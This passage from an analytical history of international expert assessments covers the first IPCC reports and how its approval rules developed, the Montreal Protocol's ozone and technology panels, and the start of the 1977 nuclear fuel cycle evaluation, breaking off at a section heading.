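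A stronger AGGG would have had more trouble satisfying the Energy Department, which wanted government officials involved. It might also have done less to prepare officials for negotiation. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the climate treaty talks, told Agrawala that the IPCC had taught many government bureaucrats about the problem and made them more ready to negotiate. But government involvement also created a lasting suspicion that governments negotiate the IPCC's summaries for political reasons. A stronger AGGG would probably have avoided much of that suspicion, but it could not have given governments the same stake in the result. It is hard to tell whether they needed that stake, because nobody tried the alternative.

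On the third alternative, Agrawala argues that the science before 1985 was too sketchy to interest governments. WMO had set up expert panels on climate in 1974 and 1975, and the first World Climate Conference in 1979 had called only for more research. He concludes that the earliest that governments could have created an intergovernmental panel was right after Villach, and that with hindsight the AGGG was "probably avoidable".

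Franz's comparison casts doubt on his reason, since the central estimate of warming hardly changed between 1979 and 1985. Unsettled science is also a reason to commission an assessment, as the American agencies themselves argued in 1986. Before 1985 governments lacked political interest, and no expert body could have created it on request.

They also probably could not have skipped the AGGG. Agrawala himself says that American dissatisfaction with the group helped trigger the IPCC, along with Tolba's campaign for a treaty. Without a treaty to head off and an expert group they distrusted, the American agencies would have had much less reason to propose a panel of governments in 1986.

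## How did the first IPCC working groups operate, and what did their 1990 report change?

The IPCC produced its first assessment in 21 months, between its opening session in November 1988 and a meeting at Sundsvall, Sweden, in August 1990. Governments were in charge of the panel, as American agencies had wanted, but nobody had decided who would check the scientists' work. According to Agrawala, the question did not come up in the negotiations that led to the panel or at its first session.

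Delegates at the first session agreed to divide the work among three working groups. Officials had considered five, because Malta wanted the panel to cover legal instruments and a possible treaty as well. Tolba proposed three in his opening speech and most delegations supported him, so Malta's subjects went to the third group. Governments had settled before the session which countries would chair the groups.

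| Working group | Subject | Chair | Outside review of the chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Climate science | John Houghton, British Meteorological Office | About 200 scientists, much as for a journal |
| II | Impacts | Yuri Izrael, a Soviet veteran of WMO | Patchy, and added under pressure |
| III | Responses | Frederick Bernthal, US State Department | None required |

### The science group

Working Group I had the easiest start because climate scientists were already well organised, knew roughly who the experts were, and were used to reviewing each other's papers. Houghton reports in the foreword to the IPCC's *Climate Change* (1990) that 170 scientists from 25 countries contributed, either at 12 workshops or in writing. Thirty-four authors wrote the 11 chapters.

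The group also invented the summary for policymakers. In February 1989 it proposed adding a "policy document" of about 20 pages to its report, and the Bureau, the small committee that coordinated the panel, asked the other two groups to do the same. Houghton's team wrote three drafts. The lead authors discussed the first in Edinburgh in February 1990, reviewers (some chosen by governments) commented on the second, and delegates agreed the final version at Windsor in May with the lead authors present. Houghton admitted that the group had not been able to accommodate a minority of opinions.

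Meadows, an American environmental writer, reported that the scientists had little trouble agreeing. She quoted Christopher Folland, a British climatologist, as saying that only in America had "a few extreme viewpoints" taken centre stage. Folland was a lead author, so he was not a neutral judge of how much dissent there was.

The authors sorted their findings by how sure they were of them. The IPCC's Overview of the whole 1990 assessment kept the same headings:

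- They were certain that a natural greenhouse effect exists and that human emissions were strengthening it.
- They calculated "with confidence" that holding the long-lived gases at their 1990 levels would require an immediate cut of more than 60 per cent in emissions from human activity.
- They predicted, from models, that without controls the world would warm by about 0.3 °C per decade (with a range of 0.2 to 0.5). That would add about 1 °C by 2025 and 3 °C before the end of the 21st century. Sea level would rise by about 65 centimetres by 2100.
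- They judged that the world had already warmed by 0.3 to 0.6 °C in a hundred years, but that natural variability could explain most of it. They did not expect to detect the human effect unequivocally for at least another decade.

This layout let the group make a strong forecast and admit in the same few pages that it could not yet prove that people had caused any warming. Readers who wanted to delay action could quote that admission, but they could not accuse the group of hiding it.

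### The impacts group

Working Group II drew on a younger field, with less agreement about who its experts were. At first it planned to have its chapters reviewed only by their own contributors. Western scientists were also uneasy about Soviet management of the group, and the Bureau pressed it to consult more widely. But in February 1990 the Bureau still let Working Groups I and II each choose their own form of review.

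The group's subgroups relied on separate studies that had used different methods. Because all three working groups worked at the same time, these studies could not start from Working Group I's results. They assumed a sea level rise of about one metre by 2100, about 50% more than Working Group I's central estimate. The Overview describes the two figures as "in line", which is true only in that one metre is within Working Group I's range, near the top.

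Some of the findings were specific:

- Climate zones could shift several hundred kilometres towards the poles in 50 years, faster than some species could follow.
- In some dry areas, warming of 1 to 2 °C with a tenth less rain could cut the water running off the land by 40 to 70 per cent.
- A one-metre rise in the sea would displace tens of millions of people and make some island countries uninhabitable.
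- The world could probably keep up its total food production, at a cost nobody had worked out, but farming could decline severely in places such as the Sahel, Brazil and Southeast Asia.

These figures left out anything people might do to adapt, such as planting different crops, so they described what could happen to a society that did not react. They were also much less certain for particular regions than for the planet as a whole, which made them less useful to a government concerned about its own rivers and farms.

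### The response group

Working Group III was closer to a diplomatic conference than to a scientific panel. Lawyers and negotiators dominated it, and the Bureau thought a journal-style review could not realistically apply to them. Two or three governments led each part of the group. For example, Japan and China led energy and industry, while Britain, Canada and Malta led legal measures.

Bernthal wrote in his introduction to the IPCC's *Policymaker Summary of Working Group III* (1990) that the group's main task was technical, and that it was not there to select or recommend political actions. Yet the summary urged governments to start negotiating a climate convention as soon as possible after the IPCC finished its report. The participants could hardly have avoided this, because the UN General Assembly had asked the panel for possible elements of a convention, and many of the people drafting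 them expected to negotiate it.

The group estimated that carbon dioxide emissions would grow from about 7 billion tonnes of carbon in 1985 to between 11 and 15 billion by 2025 if governments did nothing. Energy accounted for 46 per cent of the warming effect that human activity added during the 1980s, CFCs and related chemicals for 24 per cent, and deforestation and other changes in land use for 18 per cent. The group recommended starting with measures such as using energy more efficiently and managing forests better, which made sense for reasons other than climate.

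Working Group III had not assessed in detail what its response options would cost, whether they were technically feasible, or whether there was a market for the technology. Ministers meeting at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in November 1989 had asked the group to examine the Toronto conference's target of a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but it had not finished that analysis when it adopted its summary in June 1990. Governments therefore got a firm estimate of the problem from Working Group I but no comparable estimate of the cost of dealing with it, which finance and energy ministries needed most.

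### Sundsvall

The full panel met at Sundsvall in August 1990 to approve the assessment and the Overview that combined its parts. Agrawala quotes Tony Brenton, a British diplomat who was there, on how the session began with children's choirs singing about the future and nearly broke down. It ended at four in the morning, a day late, with most of the delegates crowded on the podium to "shout at each other".

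Part of the argument is visible in the differences between the Overview and the summaries that the working groups had agreed earlier in the summer. The science hardly changed, and the sea level forecast in Working Group I's *Policymakers Summary* passed into the Overview almost word for word, but the language on who should act did change. In June, Working Group III had agreed that rich and poor countries had "a common responsibility" for climate change. In the August Overview this became "a common but varied responsibility", and industrialised countries "should take the lead". The Overview also has a new sentence accepting that poor countries would naturally put economic growth first.

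Another addition recorded that many countries, most of them developing, wanted the UN General Assembly to decide where and when to hold the treaty talks. Some of these changes may date from the drafting between June and August, but they are the kind that governments would make. The 1992 climate treaty includes the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities", so the wording on which countries should act first may have lasted longer than most of the forecasts.

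### From the report to the treaty

The IPCC was at first meant to do more than inform the treaty talks. In October 1989 WMO and UNEP set up a small task force on a climate convention, with three members from the IPCC's legal subgroup. Tolba hoped it would work as quietly as the expert group that had prepared the ozone convention and keep the talks out of the General Assembly.

Large developing countries, especially Brazil and Mexico, did not want this. They distrusted a panel in which few developing countries had taken part, and saw climate change as an economic development issue rather than a technical one. At a meeting of government representatives in September 1990 they pressed for the General Assembly to take charge, and the United States eventually supported them. According to the IPCC's timeline, the Assembly noted the report's findings later that year and decided to start negotiations.

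An Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee under Jean Ripert first met in February 1991. Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, addressed every session. In 1992 the panel published a supplement that confirmed its main findings, and that June governments signed the climate convention at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro.

Ripert told Agrawala that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. Agrawala gives this weight because Ripert was a diplomat with no scientific stake in the panel. But Ripert had chaired the panel's committee on developing countries, so he was not an outsider. The sequence of events also suggests that the IPCC mattered less than he claimed. Some sort of negotiation was probably coming anyway, since the General Assembly had asked for possible treaty elements before the IPCC had written anything, Tolba had wanted a treaty since 1985, and ministers were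 discussing targets in 1989.

The IPCC plausibly affected when the treaty came, who took part and what the negotiators had to work from. Governments' own officials had approved its forecast of warming at a rate "greater than that seen over the past 10,000 years", and several accounts credit that forecast with moving governments towards talks. According to Ripert, Working Group III's list of possible treaty elements also gave the negotiators a starting point.

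The IPCC did not get governments to accept binding limits, which the United States still refused in 1992. The missing cost estimates may not explain this, because American officials were already worried about the expense in 1986, and a careful estimate could as easily have strengthened their case as weakened it. The report also did not bring about the largest cut in greenhouse gases that governments agreed to in 1990, the faster phase-out of CFCs. They decided that in June under the ozone treaty, two months before the IPCC met at Sundsvall.

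### How the rules hardened

The informal methods of 1988–90 depended on trust, which did not last once money was at stake. As the treaty took shape, American fossil-fuel companies became interested in the panel through two lobbying groups, the Global Climate Coalition and the Climate Council. Negotiators also needed to know that a report would withstand their opponents' attacks. In 1991 the Bureau told the working groups to have the 1992 supplement reviewed as widely as possible, so that governments would accept it.

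A task force on the IPCC's structure reported to a session in Harare in November 1992. It wanted the same review procedure for every group and a more open selection of authors and reviewers. The IPCC also gave the two weaker groups, II and III, new subjects. By the second assessment in 1995, Working Group II covered the impacts of climate change and the technical means of adapting to it and limiting it, while Working Group III covered economic and social questions. The IPCC dropped legal measures because the negotiators now had their own committee.

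In June 1993 the panel adopted formal rules:

1. Outside experts review a draft first. They include published specialists, people on lists supplied by governments, and nominees of international organisations.
2. All member governments then review a second draft, along with the experts from the first round.
3. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, at a plenary session of the working group concerned. They do not go through the underlying chapters in this way.

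For Working Group II's 1995 report, 700 experts from 58 countries took part in the first round of review. Each chapter had between 20 and 60 reviewers, while few scientific journals use more than a handful. But Agrawala, who worked for that group, found three problems with the process. American industry groups submitted the same comments several times, through individual experts, an organisation and the US government's review. Reviewers who agreed with a passage seldom said so, so authors could end up changing it to satisfy a few critics. The authors also largely decided for themselves which comments to act on.

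### The chapter on social costs

The last of these gaps may have contributed to the IPCC's worst failure of the 1990s. One chapter of Working Group III's second report estimated the monetary damage from climate change, including the value of lives lost. It valued a life in the rich OECD countries at $1.5 million and a life in a developing country at $150,000. In July 1995 governments refused to approve the group's report, the first time this had happened.

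The figures came from a standard method in which economists ask how much people would pay to reduce a small risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $150 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $1.5 million to prevent one expected death. People with a tenth of the income might pay $15 each, or $150,000 in total. A government can reasonably use such figures to decide how much to spend on road safety for its own citizens. Adding them up across the world is more questionable, because it counts a death in India as a tenth of a death in Germany. It also makes the total damage look smaller if most of the deaths would be in poor countries, which weakens the case for rich countries to cut their emissions.

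Agrawala thinks the panel could have avoided the failure if someone outside the writing team had checked how the team handled critical comments. Tol, an economist and one of the chapter's authors, blames the governments in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022). He writes that India in particular took offence, and that the Bureau sided with governments when it should have defended the academic literature. The summary that governments finally accepted disowned the chapter.

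Tol is right that the authors had reported what economists had published. But adding up unequal values is an ethical choice, and the governments of the people assigned the lower value had good reason to contest it. Another review by economists might not have caught the problem, since most were used to the method. The IPCC later appointed review editors to check how authors handle comments, roughly the remedy Agrawala had described the panel as considering.

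### Bringing in developing countries

The dispute over social costs would have gone differently a few years earlier, because few developing countries would have been there to object. Agrawala counted 14 countries from outside the OECD at the panel's plenary sessions in 1988, 48 in 1990 and 98 in 1995.

The panel brought in experts from developing countries mainly by paying for their travel. In 1989 it spent $254,000 on 85 trips by 80 experts, and over the years it has spent nearly half of its trust fund on such trips. The 1993 rules required every chapter to have at least one lead author from a developing country, and every working group to have two chairs, one of them from a developing country. Ripert's committee had warned in 1990 that attendance was not enough, because developing countries also lacked information, trained scientists, money and coordination between ministries.

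The panel could do little about most of these problems. In 1997 fewer than eight professional staff ran its secretariat and all three working groups. In many countries the weather service received the IPCC's letters and did not pass them on to the energy or transport ministry. Roberto Acosta-Moreno, a Cuban lead author, said the panel's work had helped train more than 50 scientists in Cuba, but noted that Cuba already had well-educated people to train. Scientists from poor countries who joined a chapter might find few studies of their own countries to assess, so authors often generalised from data collected in rich ones.

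The numbers are therefore stronger evidence of legitimacy than of better science. Legitimacy still mattered a good deal. Brazil and Mexico had helped to take the treaty talks away from the IPCC partly because they did not feel represented in it.

### Should governments approve every line?

Line-by-line approval makes a summary hard to disown. It also gives many poorer governments their only open forum for asking authors whether they considered comments from those governments' experts. The procedure has not prevented strong findings. In 1995 delegates approved the sentence "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on climate", and Tim Wirth, the chief American negotiator, used it to argue for a binding treaty.

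The usual objection to approving the summaries by consensus is that any government can hold up the rest. Oil exporters want the summaries to stress uncertainty, while low-lying islands want them to stress danger. Rich countries prefer to talk about future emissions and poor ones about past emissions. Agrawala points out that all of these accounts can be accurate, so the fight is mostly about emphasis. He suggested letting a large majority approve the text, because only one or two governments were usually blocking it. The outvoted governments could then disown the result, however.

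The best-documented case of heavy cutting comes from the fifth assessment, in 2014. The draft summary for Working Group III explained that countries find it hard to cooperate on emissions because each gains from the others' cuts whether or not it makes any itself. According to Tol, this passage was cut during the approval session. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped write the underlying chapter, reported that delegates accepted the section on international cooperation only after almost three quarters of the text was removed. Delegates also removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income.

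Tol argues from this and other cases that officials will put up with criticism of their plans, which they can still change, but resist being told that past policies failed. If he is right, line-by-line approval suited the 1990 report unusually well, because there was almost no climate policy to criticise. He expects much more trouble with the seventh assessment, whose authors will have to say how far governments have missed their targets. He proposes putting research and higher education authorities in charge of the IPCC instead of the officials who make climate policy.

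His evidence is stronger for economics than for the IPCC as a whole. His main examples all come from economics or the economic assumptions behind emissions forecasts, subjects on which he has long argued with the panel. He also writes that the panel's structure excludes studies weighing the costs of climate policy against its benefits, but then describes discussions of the economic damage from climate change in the third, fifth and sixth assessments. Governments mostly kept this material out of the summaries but left it in the chapters. That matters because few ministers read the chapters, but it is milder censorship than deleting the work.

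The 1990 comparison and the 2014 cuts both suggest that delegates have generally left the physical science unchanged and fought over responsibility, money and blame.

Approval can also fail completely. In October 2025, governments met in Nairobi to approve the summary of the seventh Global Environment Outlook, UNEP's main assessment of the state of the environment. They could not agree, mostly because of passages on fossil fuels, plastics and similar subjects, and UNEP published the full report that December without an approved summary. The United States stayed away for most of the meeting, then joined remotely to reject most of the text. Robert Watson, one of the report's chairs, said a small number of countries had hijacked the process. Watson had been a lead author of the first chapter of the IPCC's 1990 report and later chaired the panel, so he had seen such sessions succeed for decades.

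The scientists' work still came out, because governments had no power to edit the chapters line by line, but it came out without a text that every government had accepted. A body whose full report depended on the same vote would have had nothing to publish. Any body that works by consensus therefore needs a plan for publishing when its members cannot agree.

### The IPCC in 2026

The panel's speed has caused friction with its users since the treaty began. In 1994 Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, who had succeeded Ripert as chair of the negotiations, complained that the panel was behaving like Dr Frankenstein, because it had helped bring the convention to life and then would not feed it on time. The panel responded with short special reports, and later with technical papers that took about six months. Staff drew the technical papers from text that governments had already approved, so the papers didn't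 need a new line-by-line approval session.

Governments now disagree about when the main reports should come out. The Paris Agreement requires them to take stock of their progress every five years, and the second stocktake ends at the UN climate summit in late 2028. Some governments want all three working groups to report before then. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in asking for the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come later (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). In October 2026 a session in Addis Ababa became the sixth in a row to end without a decision.

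*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out the case for waiting. The panel chose its authors only in August 2025, which would leave them less than three years, and critics of the faster schedule think that fitting the science to a diplomatic calendar would politicise it. Less also seems to be at stake than the dispute suggests, because the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028 and only the science report would be out by then under any of the four schedules still being discussed. However, ministers at the summit could still use a report on cutting emissions published in September 2028, but not one published in July 2029.

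The panel has also lost the United States, which first proposed it. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the climate convention. Individual American scientists can still write chapters, but their government had long been one of the panel's main funders, and its departure has probably worsened the panel's existing shortage of money.

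Governments in Addis Ababa also failed to agree on a budget. They met again online in early December and approved one for 2027, which lets work on the reports continue, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the IPCC's announcement of the deal "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions. Governments postponed the decision on the schedule until a March 2027 session in Singapore. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had said they needed to decide by the end of 2026 for the reports to be ready in time for the stocktake.

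## Why did ozone assessments lead to regulation so quickly?

In 1987, in their first treaty limiting CFCs, governments agreed only to cut them by half. In June 1990 they agreed to stop producing them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to the start of 1996. Expert panels supplied the technical case for both changes. Some American officials did not want this process repeated on climate.

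However, regulation came quickly only at the end. Scientists first warned about CFCs in 1974, and a decade of assessments followed without any international limits.

### Ten years of rival assessments

The ozone layer, in the stratosphere, absorbs most of the sun's UV-B radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. CFCs do not burn and are not poisonous, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and cleaning fluids. They are so stable that they last until they reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules, because the reaction does not use it up.

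Governments commissioned separate assessments of ozone loss, and the estimates kept changing. Ravishankara, Newman and colleagues recall that a 1981 assessment by WMO and American agencies found that up to about 15 per cent of the ozone could be lost by the middle of the 21st century. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its own estimate from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. Governments that preferred to wait could cite the latest revision.

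Studies of substitutes were no more help. In 1979 the Rand Corporation, a research institute, and a committee of the Academy both studied how far the United States could cut its use of CFCs, relying heavily on surveys and interviews in the industry. Rand concluded that the country could cut its use by at most 25 per cent at any price, and the committee put the limit at 50 per cent. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, discusses both studies in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002) and writes that experts disagreed widely at the time, but that supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut the industry's claims. The engineers who had that knowledge worked for the companies facing regulation, which would not have gained by lending them to regulators. Parson's history of the regime, *Protecting the ozone layer* (2003), describes the years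 from 1976 to 1985 as a search for "knowledge-based resolution".

### One assessment for both sides

The United States and the European Community were the main opposing sides in the treaty talks, but their agencies worked on the same scientific assessment. NASA, UNEP, the European Commission and a German research body were among the partners in WMO's *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* (1985), which came out in three volumes in 1986.

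In 1985, nobody could yet tell ozone loss caused by CFCs from natural variation, according to *Synthesis of the Reports* (Albritton and Kuijpers 1999), a review of the treaty's first decade. Scientists predicted substantial losses in later decades if emissions kept growing, and a recovery that would take decades or centuries. Unlike before, negotiators on both sides had the same prediction.

In March 1985 governments adopted an ozone convention in Vienna that set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole" or could yet explain it. In Montreal in September 1987, governments agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century. They also agreed to freeze their use of three halons, the bromine compounds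 in some fire extinguishers.

Evidence of actual damage came within months. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, more than 100 scientists whom NASA had organised to recheck the measurements, reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. It also found that chlorine from human activity was mainly responsible for the Antarctic hole. Later that month DuPont, which had about a quarter of the world CFC market according to Dialogue Earth, announced that it would phase out its production. According to an INSEAD business-school case (2026), this decision sped up the whole industry's change.

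### Panels with a deadline

The Montreal Protocol requires governments to review its limits on chemicals at least every four years, starting in 1990. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each review, and the panels have a year to report. Neither OTA nor the IPCC had such a rule. Governments had therefore scheduled a decision before each panel started work, and the experts knew who would use their findings and when.

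Governments set up four panels in October 1988, before the Montreal Protocol took effect, to cover ozone science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Robert Watson, who later chaired the IPCC, co-chaired the science panel. The technology and economics panels merged after 1990.

| Meeting | What the experts had reported | What governments decided on CFCs for developed countries |
|---|---|---|
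| Montreal, 1987 | Large losses likely if emissions kept growing; none yet proven | 50% cut by the end of the century |
| London, 1990 | Ozone already falling; a cut of at least 95% feasible by 2000 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, 100% by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Losses larger than expected; near-total phase-out feasible between 1993 and 1997 | 100% cut by the start of 1996 |

The panels also told governments what each schedule would achieve, so delegates could see roughly how many years each concession would delay the end of the ozone hole. Scientists thought the hole would persist until chlorine in the stratosphere fell back to about 2 parts per billion, its level in the 1970s. According to UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991), written by the panels' chairs, this would never have happened under the 1987 limits, but would happen in about 2066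 under the London schedule. Ending CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride three years sooner would bring the date forward to 2059. Also ending the solvent methyl chloroform sooner and limiting HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that many firms were adopting as a stopgap, would bring it forward to 2052.

### The technology panel

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel is the closest thing in these cases to a lasting international technology assessment body. Its organisers decided in 1988 that private companies had most of the knowledge they needed. They set up separate committees for refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and halons, and filled them largely with engineers from firms that used the chemicals. The first report was written by 110 experts from 22 countries. The organisers at first excluded CFC manufacturers because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction. They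 admitted the manufacturers from 1990.

Each committee takes a use of a chemical and asks whether something else can do the job, by what date and at what cost. In 1989 the panel counted a replacement as technically feasible if it would not substantially affect the product's performance and reliability. UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989) gives the view of the economists, who dealt with cost separately, that the world could halve its CFC use at little or no net cost, but that ending it in much less than ten years would force firms to scrap equipment early. In 1991 the panel estimated that moving the end date from 2000 to 1997 could cost several billion dollars in refrigeration and air conditioning alone.

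The governments' requests were just as specific. In 1990 they asked for the earliest technically feasible date for phasing out methyl chloroform, and for the cost. In 1991 they asked what phasing out all the controlled substances earlier, "for example by 1997", would involve. The panel answered by the end of that year. A working group of governments was due to review the findings in April 1992, and governments made the decision in Copenhagen that November.

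The panel now has 18 to 22 members and each committee about 20, with a target of roughly half from developing countries. Governments nominate the members, who serve as individuals and take no instructions. Under UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, the panel may not recommend policy or judge national plans. It must work by consensus, record minority views, and pass each committee's report to governments unaltered, apart from agreed corrections. Governments therefore have considerable control over who sits on the panel but, unlike in the IPCC, almost none over the content of its reports.

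Engineers from companies with a stake in the outcome could slant the results. According to Parson, the main safeguard was to choose members whose interests conflicted. Firms selling competing substitutes sat beside users who would have to pay if the change went too fast, and all of them knew the subject well enough to spot an exaggerated claim.

The current rules also require members to declare their interests every year, including patents, shares, jobs and consultancies, and to report any change within 30 days. A member who withholds something as commercially confidential must say so and stay out of all discussion of that topic. The panel can exclude a member from an area of work by a three-quarters vote. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest. UNEP publishes the declarations, which show that one of the co-chairs is a full-time employee of the US Environmental Protection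 Agency (EPA) and works on the American transition away from these chemicals.

Opposing interests offer less protection when the question is narrow. The panel's task was to replace chemicals that harm ozone, and in 1989 it judged that HCFCs and a related group, HFCs, would be essential for early cuts. HFCs do not harm ozone, but many are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to amend the treaty to reduce them as well. The 1989 synthesis had listed the warming effect of each chemical, so the problem was not hidden. By those figures, the main HFC caused only about a tenth as much warming as the CFC it replaced, so the switch still helped the climate.

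### Cleaning circuit boards without CFC-113

Electronics firms used CFC-113 to wash circuit boards after soldering. It was also a solvent for precision parts, metal and dry cleaning, and these uses together made up about 16 per cent of the world's consumption of controlled CFCs. The date for ending it moved in four steps:

1. In 1989 the solvents committee, chaired by Stephen Andersen of the EPA, found no single substitute for CFC-113 but a great many partial ones. They included water-based cleaning, alcohols, solvents derived from plants, and processes that needed no cleaning at all. Together these could replace every use by 2000.
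2. In 1990 governments in London set 2000 as the end date for CFC-113 and the other main CFCs.
3. In 1991 the committee reported that developed countries already limiting these solvents could finish between 1992 and 1994, and other countries between 1995 and 2000. That November, Los Angeles Times (1991) reported, Andersen told a US Senate subcommittee that developed countries could stop producing all CFCs by 1997 or earlier.
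4. In 1992 governments in Copenhagen brought the end of production in developed countries forward to 31 December 1995.

Instead of waiting for these decisions, AT&T, Boeing, Ford and others formed a cooperative that wrote practical manuals with the EPA. Andersen co-wrote at least one of them, *Conservation and Recycling Practices for CFC-113 and Methyl Chloroform* (Thome, Allen and colleagues, 1991). The EPA lists others in the series on water-based cleaning and on soldering that leaves nothing to wash off. So Andersen, who led the assessment of how fast firms could change, was also helping them change faster. This would be a serious fault in a neutral observer, but it probably made the committee's forecasts come true sooner.

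The deadline for methyl chloroform moved even further. In 1989 the panel thought a 90 per cent cut by 2000 was feasible, and governments meeting in London allowed production until 2005. Two years later they chose the same 1995 deadline as for CFC-113, although methyl chloroform had many thousands of small users. The deadline ended production but not use, and a trade column, NMFRC's *Degreasing Solvents, Old and New*, told metal finishers that legally imported methyl chloroform would still be on sale for some time.

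### Was it the science, the industry or the treaty?

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before the science was clear. UNEP's 1989 synthesis describes the protocol as based on a "theoretical prediction". Many people credit clear science for the quick regulation, and Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the ozone story showed how critical a role scientists can play. But clearer science explains the later tightening of the protocol much better than it explains the signing. Between 1988 and 1991 scientists attributed the ozone hole to chlorine and bromine, and found losses over both hemispheres in spring and summer as well as winter. Strong evidence is not enough by itself, though, as the climate talks have shown since 1990.

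*We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, from the Geneva foundation GESDA, gives two more reasons, that few parties had a stake and that substitutes were within technical reach. There were few producers but many users throughout. The small number of producers cannot explain the timing, since there were just as few during the ten years of deadlock, when the same firms resisted controls. Having few producers did help once DuPont changed its mind, because that one company's decision covered a quarter of the market.

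The availability of substitutes is harder to judge. DuPont had identified the main HFC as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, so in one sense a substitute already existed. But the panel expected HFCs and HCFCs to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, a study of patents and scientific articles, found that research on alternatives grew substantially because of the treaty's limits. The increase took time to appear, whereas patents should have jumped once, immediately after the signing, if companies had been hiding finished substitutes. New chemicals were also a small part of the solution. C2ES (2015), an American climate policy centre, estimates that recycling, lower emissions and methods that did not use such chemicals replaced up to 85 per cent of ozone-depleting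 substances.

Falkner (2005) is the most serious challenge to the idea that the panels made regulation happen quickly. He argues that the user industries' conversion plans and the producers' new technology shaped how fast governments could end CFC use. On this view, the technology panel mostly recorded what companies were already doing. The figures partly support him. According to Hansard (1990), Britain halved its CFC use between 1986 and 1989, nearly ten years before the treaty required it. By 1991, world consumption was 40 per cent below its 1986 level.

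Parson agrees that companies stayed ahead of the rules, but he thinks the panel was one of the reasons. Its committees had more expertise on each problem than even the largest firm, and members then persuaded others in their industries. The two accounts are hard to separate because the same engineers wrote the assessments and converted the factories, and because no comparable industry faced the same limits without a panel.

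The best evidence for Parson's view comes from differences within the regime. He found that the panel's work was technically weak when companies believed they could block further controls, because they did not send serious people. It also suffered when a judgment could determine whether particular firms succeeded or failed, because their experts stopped sharing information. The treaty, calendar and format were the same in these cases, and only the companies' incentives differed. Parson was trying to persuade climate policymakers to copy the model, so he had a reason to present its successes favorably, but these failures don't fit a simple success story.

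The binding 50 per cent cut of 1987 therefore seems to be the main reason regulation came so quickly. Before it, a company that admitted it could manage without CFCs invited regulation. Afterwards, companies had to find replacements anyway, and the technology panel was a good place to look for them. The treaty's precise questions then led the engineers to turn what they knew into dates. Without the cut, those questions would probably have produced little, since Rand and the Academy had asked a precise question in 1979 and received the industry's answer.

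### The panels today

The panels still report on the same schedule. IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations, described their 2022 assessments as the foundation for the talks. The science panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The technology panel publishes progress reports between the main assessments, and governments have asked it to estimate again how much money the treaty's fund for developing countries needs.

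In 2024 the science panel answered a request from governments about HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. According to NRDC, an American environmental group, reported emissions dropped sharply around 2014, but atmospheric measurements did not show the same fall. Studies suggest that eastern and northern China could account for 20 to 50 per cent of the gap, which leaves at least half of it unexplained.

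## What happened when international assessments took on nuclear technology and farm biotechnology?

The ozone panels could rely on engineers from the companies they were assessing, because a treaty had already given those companies a reason to share what they knew. Between 1976 and 2008, governments also commissioned assessments of the nuclear fuel cycle, the detection of secret nuclear tests, and farming, including genetically modified (GM) crops. On these subjects, countries or companies still wanted opposite things.

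### Why Carter asked for a study of nuclear fuel

Two steps in handling nuclear power fuel can also produce material for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits easily and, if continued far enough, produces weapons material. Reprocessing dissolves used fuel and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into a weapon. A country that stores or buries its used fuel instead of reprocessing it has a "once-through" cycle and never handles separated plutonium. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

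In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely. He also proposed an international study of alternative fuel cycles and of ways to guarantee fuel to countries that shared his aims. Britain, France, West Germany and Japan were wary. They already reprocessed fuel or planned to, and several hoped to use the plutonium in fast breeder reactors, which can make more fuel than they burn. Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on the subject, wrote in *Non-proliferation Planning Assumptions* (1980) that Carter wanted to keep reprocessing from spreading to new countries and did not mean to impose his will on those four. Smith had also told the president, in his *Memorandum From Ambassador-at-Large and Special Representative for Non-Proliferation Matters Smith*, that many nuclear countries saw American policy as an effort to deny them autonomy.

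The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) therefore had to judge whether a country could run nuclear power without gaining an easy route to a bomb, a question on which its members already disagreed. The United States had a say over what many countries did with fuel it had supplied, and while the study ran it consented to reprocessing only case by case. The National Security Archive's *Nonproliferation Planning Assumptions* (1980), a declassified paper that American agencies wrote for Carter, describes this policy and some Canadian, Australian and European policies as interim until the study ended.

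In March 1978, without waiting for the assessment, Congress passed a law requiring the government to renegotiate its existing supply agreements. Smith complained that this made new international arrangements harder to work out.

### Who ran the evaluation

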